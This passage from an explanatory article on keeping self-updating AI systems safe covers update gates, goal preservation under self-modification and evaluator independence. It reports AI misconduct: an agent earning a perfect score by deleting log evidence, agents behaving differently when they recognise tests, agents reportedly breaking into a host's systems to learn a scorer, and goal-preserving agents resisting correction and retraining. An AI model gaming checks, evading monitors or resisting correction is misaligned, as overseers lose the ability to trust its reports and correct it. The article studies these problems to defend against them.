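where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction bet each time. If the candidate is no better, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 5\%$, the gate accepts once the stake reaches 20. The developer can check after every task and stop early when the result is clear, which would inflate the errors of an ordinary test. *PACE* reports that a version with a limit on errors over the whole run was sometimes so cautious that it missed a real improvement.

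*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) describes a gate that limits the expected share of accepted updates that are bad. Each acceptance lets the gate be slightly less strict with later candidates, because one bad update is a smaller share of twenty accepted updates than of two. A language model uses the history to set how much of the remaining budget goes to each candidate, but it must do so before the gate receives that candidate's results.

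In tests with two language models on question answering, reading and programming tasks, a simple gate accepted any update that raised the score, and on average 45.59% of the updates it accepted weren't improvements. With the new gate, that figure was 2.78%, and the average largest drop from an earlier peak shrank from about five points to 0.05. The new gate also led to higher final scores than other statistical gates. Its guarantee assumes that reusing test tasks inflates a bad candidate's scores by no more than a set amount.

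A limit on the share of bad updates seems sensible for programming ability. If 2.78% of the 52 updates accepted in a year are bad, that is one or two updates, and the good ones should more than make up for them. The limit is a poor fit for refusals, because fifty improvements in code quality don't make up for one update that makes the assistant help with a cyberattack. Gao and colleagues also count an update as bad only if it loses a set amount compared with the previous version. When that amount is above zero, smaller losses don't count, so they could add up as in the first medical simulation.

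*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) combines the lifetime budget with checks for changing conditions in a single gate for updates. An agent that proposes its own edits may find and exploit any tolerance the test leaves, and an accepted edit can change the tasks used to judge later edits. Established theorems cover the gate's separate parts, but the paper does not prove that the combination is safe. It also warns that the gate may refuse every update indefinitely.

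### Limits on distance from the original

All of these tests measure particular behaviours. A developer could instead limit how much the system's behaviour changes in any respect, in the hope of covering harms that nobody thought to test. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original gives answer $x$ with probability $P(x)$ and the new version with probability $Q(x)$, then

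$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

in units called nats. It is zero when the two versions behave identically.

By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any given behaviour differs between the two versions by at most $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. Even a divergence of 0.02 nats gives a bound of $\sqrt{0.02/2}=0.1$, which allows a behaviour to become ten percentage points more likely. A rise of nearly that size is possible for a behaviour that starts at about 50%.

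The exact limit is lower for rare behaviours, but it still allows large increases. Within 0.02 nats, compliance with a harmful request can rise from 1% to about 4.4%. A severe harm that the original model would do once in a million times can become almost a one-in-fifty event, because the formula weights each answer by how often the *original* gave it, so a new bad habit adds little to the measured distance. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ limits new habits more strictly, but that harm can still reach roughly 0.3%, nearly 3,000 times its starting rate. Distance limits can keep an assistant's common behaviour stable, but they are far too loose to replace direct tests for rare, severe harms.

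Averaging makes the limit even looser. An average of 0.02 nats over all requests could mean no change on 99% of them and a change of 2 nats on the remaining 1%. A 2-nat change is enough for the refusal rate on those requests to fall from 99% to about 13%.

### Certified retention with held-out anchors

One way round the averaging problem is to limit the largest change. Ariq and Shahid (2026), in *Certified Behavioral Retention for Continual Adaptation with Held-Out Anchors*, keep a store of past inputs, called anchors, and exclude them from training. When an update is ready, their gate compares the old and new versions on every anchor and finds the one where behaviour has changed most. If that change is over the limit, the gate doesn't have to reject the whole update. It can mix the old weights $\theta$ with the proposed weights $\hat\theta$,

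$$\theta(a)=(1-a)\,\theta+a\,\hat\theta,$$

and commit the largest share $a$ for which every anchor stays within the limit. It needs no correct answers for the anchors, since it only compares two versions with each other.

The check guarantees that behaviour on the stored anchors has changed no more than the limit $\epsilon$. To extend this to other inputs, Ariq and Shahid need two assumptions. Every input that matters must lie within a distance $\rho$ of some anchor, and the divergence must change by at most $L$ per unit of distance as one moves between inputs. Then the divergence is at most

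$$\epsilon+L\rho$$

everywhere in the protected region. Both assumptions are hard to meet. If the inputs fall into 1,000 kinds and the rarest makes up one in 10,000, their formula calls for about 99,000 random anchors to be 95% sure of covering every kind. Ariq and Shahid accordingly recommend choosing anchors for rare hazards deliberately.

The guarantee also weakens over long tasks and many updates. For a task of $H$ steps with a divergence of at most $\kappa$ at each step, the average reward per step, on a scale from 0 to 1, can change by up to $\sqrt{H\kappa/2}$. With $\kappa=0.02$, this limit is 0.71 for a task of 50 steps. At 100 steps it reaches 1, so the bound no longer rules anything out. For one-step tasks, each update can change the reward by up to 0.1, so the bound rules nothing out after ten updates. Because the gate compares each version with the one before it, Ariq and Shahid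 advise developers to also track total change against a stable reference.

In the experiment, a very simple model used readings from smartphone motion sensors to recognise six activities, such as walking and sitting. The model learned from five groups of people in turn.

| Method | Final accuracy | Average loss on each group from its best |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every update | 93.0% | 1.0 point |
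| Gate with a limit of 0.05 nats | 88.5% | 0.0 points |
| No updates after the first group | 84.4% | 0.0 points |

The gate prevented the measured forgetting, but the model gained only about half as much as it could have. Ordinary replay, in which the model also practises on stored examples with their correct answers, reached 93.2% and lost 0.85 points. Whether the gate is worth using depends on how much damage one point of forgetting does, and in activity recognition it seems unlikely to do much. Ariq and Shahid did not estimate $\rho$ or $L$ for these data, so the results show that the check on the anchors works but do not confirm the wider guarantee. They have not tested the gate on a language model.

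### SafeAdapt

*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) gives a stronger guarantee, but in a much more limited setting. It identifies a set of safe weights before any further training, then keeps the training inside that set. This rules out unsafe updates, so no acceptance test for old safety behaviour is needed afterwards.

The method starts from an agent that already behaves safely on one task, and a rule that labels each action in each situation as safe or unsafe. It lists every situation in which some action is unsafe. Then it searches for the largest box around the current weights, defined by an allowed range for each weight, in which every combination of weights leads to safe actions in all those situations. To check a box, it carries the ranges through the network's calculations and finds the lowest possible total probability of the safe actions.

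If a situation has $M$ safe actions, their total probability must exceed $M/(M+1)$. With three safe actions and one unsafe action, the threshold is 75%. The unsafe action then has a probability below 25%, while the most likely safe action must be above 25%, so an agent that always takes its most likely action acts safely. During later training, any weight that leaves its range is reset to the nearest end of that range.

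The proof needs several conditions:

- The situations and actions are finite in number, and the labelling rule covers all of them.
- Every situation has at least one safe action.
- The original agent already passes the threshold.
- The agent always takes its likeliest action and never picks at random.

Anisimov and colleagues trained an agent to cross a small frozen lake without falling into holes, then trained it on a second lake with the holes elsewhere and tested it again on the first. After unrestricted training on the second lake, only 10% of its crossings of the first were safe. A standard method that discourages changes to important weights raised this to 60%, and SafeAdapt raised it to 100%. All three versions solved the second lake every time. In a game about avoiding poisoned apples, no version picked one up on the old task, but both alternatives to SafeAdapt would have chosen an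 unsafe move in about 7% of the risky situations. SafeAdapt lost a little performance on the second lake when the grid grew to eight squares by eight.

Because the box stays centred on the original weights, the guarantee doesn't weaken over many updates the way the anchor bound does. But it covers only the old task, and the box may contain no weights that do the new task well. The coding assistant meets hardly any of the conditions. There is no complete list of harmful requests, nobody can label every possible answer, and language models usually choose their words partly at random. Anisimov and colleagues also expect the boxes to become too restrictive for larger networks. SafeAdapt might suit a small component that faces a limited set of situations, such as a module that decides which commands the assistant may run.

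### Small weekly updates or rare tested releases

The developer can test the coding assistant as a whole only by sampling, and has to decide how often to do it. Under the lifetime budget, a year of weekly tests takes roughly 210,000 harmful prompts for each version compared, while testing four releases a year takes about 8,700. Running 210,000 short prompts is affordable, but writing that many new and realistic ones is harder.

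Releasing less often also makes small losses easier to find. Suppose each weekly update lowers the score by a tenth of a point. Ruling out a loss that small takes about 122,000 prompts per version, so in practice no weekly test will reveal it. After ten updates the loss is a full point, and a single test with 1,225 prompts has a 95% chance of rejecting the result. If the test rejects it, the developer has to go back through the saved versions to find which update was responsible. Four releases a year also leave time for people to attack the candidate, read samples of its work and repeat parts of the pre-release trial, which they couldn't do between Sunday night and Monday morning.

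Weekly updates bring improvements and corrections sooner. In the medical simulation where large improvements were available in every round, the strictest policy averaged 75% accuracy over the run, compared with 79% for approving everything. A strict policy can also keep a bad behaviour in place, since removing it counts as a change. Ariq and Shahid therefore want explicit exceptions, authorised by a person, for corrections to harmful behaviour.

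Feng and colleagues say that their policies with error limits can't control errors indefinitely without a large loss in average performance. They suggest that combining a thorough expert review every couple of years with automatic approval between reviews might work better. The coding assistant changes much faster than medical software, so its developer might approve small updates each week if they pass an automatic test against the original, and run the full evaluation every three months.

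The developer should be careful about making each version that passes a full evaluation the new reference. If each one is allowed to score a point below the last, the assistant can still fall to 79%, though over five years instead of five months. A better rule, based on one of the medical policies, is to replace the reference only with a version that has proved better than it. For refusals, that would usually mean keeping the original.

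If programmers would hardly notice the difference between weekly and monthly weight updates, the developer should probably choose monthly. But it can't run 1,555 or more prompts for every update to the notes, which the assistant writes all day for 1,000 separate teams. The developer could hold new notes back and test them in nightly batches, but then a correction that a programmer typed in the morning would have no lasting effect until the next day. More realistically, it would restrict what a note may contain, let notes take effect immediately, and rely on noticing problems afterwards.

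## Whether a system that rewrites itself keeps its goals

An acceptance test that relies on a sample always leaves some chance of letting a bad update through. A proof that the update is good would rule this out, provided its assumptions were true. Theorists studied the stricter condition of requiring a proof years before large language models existed, to find out whether a program could rewrite itself many times and still pursue its original goal.

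### Changing only after a proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code as soon as it has proved that the rewrite is useful. One part of the program interacts with the outside world and can start as any ordinary learning algorithm. Another part searches for proofs, using axioms (statements assumed true) about the hardware, the environment and the program's starting code. The axioms also define a utility function $u$, typically the expected total reward over the rest of the program's lifetime.

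The searcher looks for a new piece of code together with a proof that

$$u(\text{run the new code now}) > u(\text{keep searching}).$$

The right-hand side is higher than it may look, because a program that keeps searching might find an even better rewrite later. A rewrite that passes is therefore better than waiting for any alternative. The proof must also account for every later rewrite that this one affects, which is Schmidhuber's answer to the worry that a useful first change might lead to a destructive second one.

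A Gödel machine can replace even its utility function, but only if it first proves that the new one is better by the standard of the old one. The original goal survives in the sense that every change has to serve it, but the proof requirement doesn't protect anything else in the machine. Schmidhuber notes that in some environments, where the best course is to repeat one rewarding action forever, the machine may delete most of its own software, including the proof searcher. If the coding assistant were a Gödel machine whose utility was the number of edits that users accept, it could stop refusing requests as soon as it had proved that this would get more edits accepted.

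A machine that must prove a rewrite is good before making it may hardly ever change. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. The machine therefore has to ignore some good rewrites, and because its time and memory are limited, it also has to ignore those whose proofs are too long. Proofs are easiest for small, well-defined changes, such as making a subroutine of the proof searcher run twice as fast.

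To prove that Sunday's update to the coding assistant's neural network is an improvement, the developer would need axioms about how programmers react to code, a formula for code quality, and an argument showing how billions of changed weights affect the response to every request a user might type. Nobody has any of these. SafeAdapt could guarantee the behaviour of a small network on a frozen lake only because its designers could list every dangerous situation in advance.

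Schmidhuber had earlier built programs that modified themselves without first proving that a change would help. They checked from time to time whether reward had come in faster since each change, and undid the change if it had not. The Darwin Gödel Machine also uses tests instead of proof.

### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

Proof also has a difficulty that better axioms and faster computers would not remove. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve building very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

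Suppose an agent runs a power station and takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal system $T$, that the action is safe. It considers handing control to a faster successor that uses the same system and the same rule. The agent can't check each of the successor's future actions, because the successor will think of things that the agent can't. It has to argue in general terms that everything the successor does will be safe, because the successor will act only when $T$ proves the action safe, and whatever $T$ proves is true.

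The agent can't prove that whatever $T$ proves is true. Write $\Box\varphi$ for "$T$ proves $\varphi$" and $T\vdash$ for what $T$ can in fact prove. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, is that

$$\text{if } T\vdash(\Box\varphi\to\varphi),\ \text{then } T\vdash\varphi.$$

Suppose an agent reasons in a formal system $T$. If $T$ could prove that any proof it gives of "opening all the valves is safe" is reliable, then it could prove that opening all the valves is safe, whether or not it is. If $T$ could prove that all its proofs are reliable, it could prove anything, including that 0 = 1. So an agent whose system is consistent can't approve a successor by proving that the successor's proofs are reliable, even if the successor is exactly as careful as the agent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

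An agent that can't prove its own formal system sound can partly work around this with a series of systems, each strong enough to prove the next one down sound. An agent using system 100 can build a successor that uses system 99. But every successor uses a weaker system than its maker, and after a hundred handovers the last one can't approve another.

Another method gives all the agents the same proof system, which includes an unspecified number $\kappa$. If a successor proves that nothing will go wrong for $\kappa$ steps, its maker may believe this for only $\kappa-1$ steps. The maker can check the present step itself, which brings the total back to $\kappa$, so the successors don't get weaker. This suits goals such as "nothing goes wrong for $\kappa$ steps", but it leaves open how an agent can justify full confidence in its own reasoning.

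Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that an agent that reasons with probabilities can avoid the obstacle, because Löb's theorem doesn't hold for such reasoning. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) follow this up with sketches of theorems about agents that maximise expected utility. In their terms, an agent trusts a later version of itself if it wouldn't prefer to modify that version when given the chance. They show that an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if it chooses its whole policy in advance, including a response to every possible observation. The main assumption is that results depend only on what the agent does, not on how it came to do it. For any policy that involves self-modification, there is then another that produces the same behaviour without it, so the modification gains nothing.

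No powerful agent could realistically settle everything in advance, but one that makes its decisions one at a time can get a worse result than if it had planned them together. Demski and colleagues describe an agent that chooses between a red and a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It earns 10 dollars for choosing green both times, 5 dollars for red both times, and nothing otherwise. Let $q$ be the agent's estimate of the probability that its other choice is red. The expected payoff is then $5q$ dollars for choosing red and $10(1-q)$ for choosing green, so if $q$ is above two-thirds at both choices, the agent picks red twice and earns 5 dollars instead of 10. It would do better to rewrite itself as an agent that plans both choices together.

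One of the theorems excludes such traps by assumption. Demski and colleagues call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable", since the agent then trusts itself only because it believes its decisions are good. They also try narrower assumptions.

### Three agents and a chess game

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would tend to preserve its goals even if it could change them, since it is more likely to achieve its present goal if its later versions pursue that goal too. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, found that whether an agent preserves its goals depends on how it evaluates its options.

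One example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves and is rewarded for playing legally and winning. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always gives the top score of 1. Suppose the agent earns an average of 0.6 points a move while it tries to win and 0.1 after it stops trying, and that each move counts for 90% as much as the one before. Earning 0.6 on every move is then worth $0.6/(1-0.9)=6$ points in total.

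| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Who it expects to choose its later moves | Value of leaving itself alone | Value of typing the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have at the time | Its present self | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present self | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Its present one | Its modified self | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent types the command because it will then give every position the highest score. In the worst case, its only goal becomes staying switched on to keep getting that score, and it could be hard to stop.

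The ignorant agent wants to win at chess but doesn't realise that changing itself will change how it plays. A command that would change it seems to make no difference, so the agent may type the command, or damage itself in some other way by accident.

The realistic agent foresees that its later self would play carelessly, and it judges those careless games by its present wish to win. It expects 0.6 points for the current move and 0.1 for each one after that, or $0.6+0.9\times 1=1.5$ in total, so it leaves its utility function alone. At time $t$ it chooses the action with the highest value of

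$$Q_t=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,u_t(h_k)\right],$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount (0.9 here), $u_t$ is its present utility function and $h_k$ is everything that has happened up to step $k$. The average $\mathbb{E}$ covers futures in which each move comes from whichever version of the agent is in charge by then.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal by its original utility function, at least in situations it actually reaches. It can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its own code. The proof assumes that the agent knows exactly how each action would modify it, and that neither its predictions about the world nor its utility depends on whether it has modified itself. The proof covers only changes the agent makes to its own policy or utility function, so a chess-playing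 agent might still tamper with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened.

Under their definitions, an algorithm that learns from experience by a fixed rule follows a single policy, no matter how much its behaviour changes. The coding assistant's Sunday training would therefore not count as self-modification, and the theorem does not guarantee that this training will preserve the assistant's goals.

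The realistic agent would also be hard to oversee. If its designers got the utility function wrong and tried to correct it, the agent would resist, because the corrected version would do worse by its current utility function. If they had built it to learn its values gradually, it would want to stop learning and keep the values it had. It might also stop trying unfamiliar actions, since exploration usually means giving up some reward. The agent that best preserves its goals therefore has a reason to oppose rollback and retraining. Demski and colleagues see this as the same problem of trust with the roles reversed, in which the system should have no wish to interfere when a person tries to modify it.

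### How a language model's goals might change

Language models have no explicit utility function, so evaluators have to infer what a model pursues from its behaviour. The coding assistant is probably most like the ignorant one of the three chess players, since nothing in its design makes it predict how a note written today will affect its choices next month.

Koch distinguishes blind modification from reflexive modification, in which the system's own picture of what it is changing helps determine the change. A language model's goals could change in either way, and *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes three routes to such change.

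#### Training during use

Developers can remove training tasks that reward bad conduct, but they don't choose the tasks that users bring. A system that learns from those tasks usually changes blindly. The LessWrong post gives an example of poor incentives from Wang and colleagues (2026), who trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs that an AI had written it. Learning to do this well also gives the agent practice in concealment. The post adds that jobs lasting several weeks may favour agents that plan ahead and judge each action by the final outcome.

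#### Reflection

A system may also reconsider its values and replace several with a simpler, broader one. Richard Ngo, a writer on AI safety, calls this value systematization. His example is a person with ordinary moral intuitions who becomes a utilitarian, concerned above all with total welfare. The outcome may be admirable, such as greater concern for animals, or appalling, such as a belief that mass murder is justified because it would end all suffering.

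Conflict between goals is a likely cause of goal change. Suppose a team wants the coding assistant to work fast and keep the product secure, and in a rushed week it can't do both. The assistant writes a note that speed comes first when a deadline is close. After several such weeks, it merges its notes into one rule that treats security checks as a preference the team can waive. The assistant now treats security as optional, even though each step seemed sensible.

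Reflection might also begin when a system meets a situation in which nobody's preferences are clear, or when it changes its mind about what exists. A model that cares about conscious beings might come to believe that consciousness is an illusion, and would have to decide what, if anything, it still cares about. Developers may even ask for reflection. In its published constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will examine the values described there and come to endorse them. A system with memory can keep the conclusions it reaches and act on them later.

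#### Shared memory

Copies of a system that read and write the same memory can pass values to each other directly. At present, values mostly spread between copies with human help. For instance, some chatbot personas have persuaded users to post prompts that recreate the same persona in other conversations. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that a desire for long-term influence is especially likely to spread, because it gives each copy a reason to shape later ones.

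Text is usually easier to oversee than weights, but it is also easier for an agent to copy. An agent whose personality is stored in a few files can copy itself by copying those files, whereas an agent that learned through its weights would first have to obtain those weights. The coding assistant's teams have separate notes, but a bad value could still spread between them through the Sunday training.

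The three routes can also reinforce each other. An agent might pick up a bad habit from its work, turn it into a long-term goal through reflection, and pass that goal on to other copies.

### Would reflection reach the goals?

One objection is that an agent can think hard about how to do a job without asking whether the job is worth doing, and developers can train it to accept its instructions. The LessWrong post replies that thinking about methods often means asking whether a subgoal is worth pursuing, so even an agent built purely for ability will learn to question goals. It concedes that this questioning may not extend to the agent's most basic goals.

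Another objection is that a model whose training has firmly established its values could reflect on them for months and agree with them each time. According to the post itself, this is plausible if the training is good enough. But the coding agent that Shao and colleagues tested refused far fewer requests for malicious code once it could read notes on its own earlier work. As far as anyone knows, that agent hadn't reconsidered its values, but the result shows that text alone can weaken trained behaviour.

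AI safety researchers disagree about whether agents that reflect on their goals will keep them. In the sequence's survey, eight of nine researchers expected continually learning agents based on language models to reflect on their goals. Only three of seven expected reflection to cause significant goal drift in early transformative agents, meaning agents able to do the tasks that make up most of the world's full-time jobs. One respondent thought conflicting tendencies and unfamiliar situations were the most likely causes of reflection, and saw less reason for it in an agent with a single goal. Another compared predicting the motives of such systems to predicting human cultural evolution.

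The survey is weak evidence. Its organizers call it low-effort, the questions were optional, and the respondents were commenting on an earlier draft of the sequence. One respondent, Mallen, made the argument about the spread of values that the sequence relies on. Even if the seven respondents had been a random sample of the field, three out of seven would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 10% to 82%. Still, the answers suggest that a researcher can expect agents to reflect without expecting their goals to drift.

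### Testing stability under reflection

Evaluators can study reflection by giving a model a list of principles and asking it to make any changes it wants. They pass the revised list to a fresh copy of the model, which may revise it again, and continue until the copies stop making changes. The LessWrong sequence suggests variations in which one model revises the list repeatedly in a single conversation, several copies debate it, or evaluators train the model on its own reasoning and see whether it becomes more settled. Evaluators can also compare how the model revises a consistent list and one that contains contradictions, which should show whether it is removing conflicts or just tends to edit any list it is given.

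It takes many rounds to tell whether a principle is stable. If each round has a 2% chance of deleting "never switch off a security check without asking" from the coding assistant's list, the principle will usually survive one round but has only a $0.98^{50}\approx 36\%$ chance of surviving 50. Running many separate chains also shows whether the final list depends on chance, as it does when the chains end up far apart. If they all arrive at much the same list, the model has a stable set of values that evaluators can inspect, even if nobody likes those values.

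A model that edits a list may still behave as before, so the developer should also compare the assistant with a frozen copy after the assistant saves its reflections in its notes. A third copy would get notes of the same length on an unrelated subject. If the assistant refuses less often with its reflections in view and returns to its earlier rate when the developer deletes them, the reflections are probably responsible.

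Other proposed experiments are meant to provoke a change of goals. Researchers could train a model to pursue one goal in some settings and a conflicting goal in others, then put it in a situation that calls for both and let it reason about the conflict. To study changes in belief, they could take a model trained only on old texts, explain a later philosophical discovery to it, and see whether its values shift. They could also train a model to believe that explorers have found a new kind of animal on the Pitcairn Islands and check whether it cares about this animal as much as about familiar ones.

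So far these are mostly proposals. Mazeika and colleagues argued in *Utility Engineering* (2025) that language models' preferences are becoming more coherent and that their political values are converging. The sequence questions how meaningful those measurements are. The measurements also compare different models, so they can't show whether one model would keep its values after months of reflecting on them.

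## Keeping the evaluator independent of the system it judges

A model that revises its own list of principles both proposes each change and judges whether it is an improvement. A system that selects its own updates does much the same, but it usually judges them by a score and keeps those that raise it. An update can raise the score by making the system better at its job or by exploiting a fault in the scoring, and the developer can't tell which from the score alone.

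Engineers who improve a fixed model by hand also run into scoring faults, but mostly by accident. A system that tries hundreds of variants of itself and builds on those that score well will find these faults much more often. It may also have access to the programs and records that produce the score.

A system that scores its own answers will tend to miss the errors it made in writing them. Suppose the coding assistant writes insecure code in 5% of its answers. If an unrelated reviewer misses one in ten of these, 0.5% of all answers are insecure and go undetected. A copy of the assistant would probably miss far more, because it has the same gaps in its knowledge. If it misses eight in ten, the figure rises to 4%.

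### A perfect score with the fault still there

Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem with the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code. They set it to reduce agents' false claims to have used tools. The check relied on markers in the agents' logs. Lo and Zhao recount that one descendant earned a perfect score by removing the markers, without fixing the false claims. Agents gamed the check more often when Zhang and colleagues did not hide the checking functions from them.

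The descendant could change the check's result by editing the evidence the check used, without editing the check itself. In a safer design, the sandbox itself would record every tool call, so that no agent's code could affect the record.

An evaluation can also mislead if the system has learned from the test questions, or if it recognises tests and behaves differently in them. These problems leave different signs, so the developer has to look for each one separately.

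### Learning from the test questions

In the simplest case, test questions end up in the assistant's notes or training data. The assistant then scores better on those questions than on new ones of the same difficulty.

Selection can produce the same gap even if the system never sees a question. Suppose the developer trains 100 candidates that are all equally good, each with a 70% chance of answering any question correctly, and gives them all a 400-question test. Chance alone spreads their scores with a standard deviation of

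$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times 0.3}{400}}\approx 2.3\text{ points}.$$

On average, the highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The top candidate will therefore score about 75.7%, which looks like a gain of almost six points. If the developer tests this candidate on 400 fresh questions, its expected score is 70% again.

The false gain is smaller if the candidates tend to fail on the same questions. If they all get the same results on 320 of the 400 questions and each has an independent 50% chance of getting each of the other 80 right, the standard deviation falls to 1.1 points and the winner looks about 2.8 points better than it is.

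Usually some candidates really are better. If $\sigma_q$ is the spread in true quality and $\sigma_e$ the spread due to chance, and both are roughly normal, the share of the winner's lead that will survive a fresh test is on average

$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}.$$

With a true spread of 2 points and the 2.3 points of noise from the independent case, 43% of a candidate's measured lead over the average is real. The best-scoring of 100 candidates would lead the average by about 7.6 points, of which about 3.3 would be real.

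Noise of this size can't explain the Darwin Gödel Machine's main result, a rise from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench. Even on a test of 100 tasks, picking the best of 80 agents that all have a true success rate of 20% would add about ten points to the score. But the agents read the logs of their own test results before proposing each change, so an independent check would need tasks from outside those logs.

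The remedy is a hidden test set that the developer rarely uses. If the developer uses it every week to pick the best candidate, it becomes another selection test. Later candidates also tend to answer the same questions in the same way as earlier ones, so lucky correct answers carry over. It helps if the people who run the hidden test report only "pass" or "fail", because the training team could use a list of failed questions to fix those specific failures, and the test would no longer be independent.

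Writing good questions takes a lot of work, and a pass or fail result gives engineers little help in finding a fault. If the developer uses the hidden test once a quarter, a problem can go unnoticed for three months. Developers of fixed models face these problems too, and they also overfit to public tests, but a system that updates weekly uses up its questions much faster.

### Recognising a test

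Test requests often look different from real ones. The company names are invented, the code is short and tidy, and there is no history of earlier work. Suppose the developer rewards the coding assistant for caution in safety exercises, while Sunday's training rewards it for speed with real users. The assistant may learn to be careful when the code looks artificial and quick when it looks real. This can happen without any intention to deceive if the assistant can tell the two situations apart and is rewarded differently in each.

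A fixed model can also learn this before its release, but each round of testing can give a learning system more examples of what tests look like, if anything from the tests reaches its notes or training. Testers can prevent this by running every test on a snapshot and deleting that copy afterwards.

A good test score can't reveal the problem, so the developer has to compare the assistant's behavior in tests with its behavior in real work. Suppose the assistant deletes files without asking in 1% of 1,000 test sessions and 4% of 1,000 similar sessions with users. Chance is very unlikely to produce a gap that large, but the real sessions may have been harder. To find out, the developer can replay two versions of the real sessions in a sandbox, one with their original details and one with the invented names and tidy files of a typical test. If the assistant is more careful in the artificial version,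 it is responding to signs of testing.

This requires permission to copy users' work, and the developer has to keep the copies secure. Finding no difference is also limited evidence, because the assistant may respond to some other sign that the developer didn't think to vary.

### Altering the evaluator

If a system has changed its evaluator, known bad cases will start to pass. The developer can check for this by running the same 100 sessions, all labelled unsafe by people, through the grading program every month. If the grader caught 95 of them in May and catches 60 in June, the June scores can't be trusted, whatever caused the change. The developer can also compare the grader's code with a copy stored elsewhere, though this would have found nothing in the case of the missing log markers.

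The coding assistant can't edit its own acceptance test directly, but it can change the test if the developer's engineers use it to maintain the testing code and approve its edits without reading them. If the grader is a copy of the assistant that always runs on the latest weights, each Sunday's training changes the grader too.

Users are also evaluators because their reactions determine what the assistant learns, but the assistant controls what they see. If it reports only the tests that passed, they will accept more of its code.

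An AI system can target its scorer without rewriting itself. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. METR, a non-profit that assesses AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

The remedy is to deny the system write access to the evaluator and the evidence it uses. People must then fix every fault in the evaluator, even when the system could find it faster.

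#### Training on the monitor's verdicts

A developer can also spoil a good evaluator without giving the system any access to it. Suppose a monitor reads the coding assistant's sessions and flags harmful actions. The assistant acts harmfully in 10% of sessions, 9% in ways the monitor catches and 1% in ways it misses. If the developer trains the assistant to avoid flags, the 9% may disappear. The 1% stays because the training doesn't discourage it, and it may grow if the hidden methods get the same work done.

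The assistant is probably safer now, but the monitor's catch rate has fallen from 90% to zero, so it reports no harmful actions. The developer can no longer use the monitor to tell whether the assistant is becoming more or less safe.

It would be better to use the flags to find the cause, such as a task that rewards cutting corners, and remove that task from training. This is slower and leaves useful training examples unused. It also doesn't fully protect the monitor, because a developer who trains ten versions and releases the one with the fewest flags is still selecting for behavior the monitor doesn't flag, although this effect is much weaker than that of training on the flags. A second monitor not used in training or selection can show how much the first one now misses.

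### A fixed evaluator or one that learns

An evaluator that never changes will miss harms that its designers did not foresee. Sheth and colleagues build this into their definition of an open-ended system, one that keeps producing things that are new but that an observer can learn to understand. Let $e_t(s)$ be the average error that an observer who stopped learning at time $t$ makes in predicting what the system produces at a later time $s$. The system counts as novel if for every such $s$ there is a still later time $r$ with

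$$e_t(r)>e_t(s).$$

An observer who stops learning therefore always meets something harder to predict. The system counts as learnable if watching it for longer reduces prediction error, meaning $e_s(r)<e_t(r)$ whenever $t<s<r$. This definition doesn't show that any real product behaves this way, and the coding assistant may not, because its job is fairly narrow. An evaluator may also correctly judge an output it couldn't have predicted.

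Some experimental evidence supports evaluators that learn. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes EVOLVE, a guardrail that labels an agent's actions safe or unsafe and writes new checking programs when it encounters new kinds of risk. One component identifies the risk, another merges the new program with older ones, and an auditor reviews the result before the guardrail can reuse it. EVOLVE beat four other guardrails in all 12 combinations of three benchmarks and four language models.

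The most relevant result comes from a version limited to risks listed in advance. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe cases that a guardrail catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, fell from 0.91 to 0.64. False alarms accounted for much of the fall, as the share of alarms that were correct dropped from 90% to 54%.

The learning version can also fall behind. When Yang and colleagues gave it easy cases first, its accuracy started near 100%, dropped when the hard cases arrived, and recovered once it had written enough new programs. A developer who checked it during the easy period would have been too confident in it.

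Its new programs often had security weaknesses. With two of the language models, more than 20% did on average, and in one group half did. Auditing cut the share from 44.78% to 8.20% for programming tasks with one model, and from 15.89% to 1.87% for finance tasks with the other. A language model produced these figures by checking for ten common types of weakness, so it may have missed some of the same flaws as the models that wrote and audited the code. The guardrail also held up well when Yang and colleagues tested it on disguised attacks, but the agents it judged were not learning to get past it.

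If an evaluator learns from the system it judges, its standards can shift as the system changes. Suppose the developer retrains the coding assistant's grader every month on code that users accepted. The assistant begins to skip confirmation before risky commands, busy users accept this, and the retrained grader stops penalizing it. The assistant's score stays at 98% all year while its conduct gets worse.

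Several rules can limit this:

- People label a fixed set of cases, and every new version of the grader must still judge them correctly.
- The old and new graders run side by side for a while, and people decide the cases on which they disagree.
- The developer never changes the grader and the assistant in the same week, so that a change in the score has one possible cause.
- The grader may add reasons for rejecting an answer, but only people may remove one.

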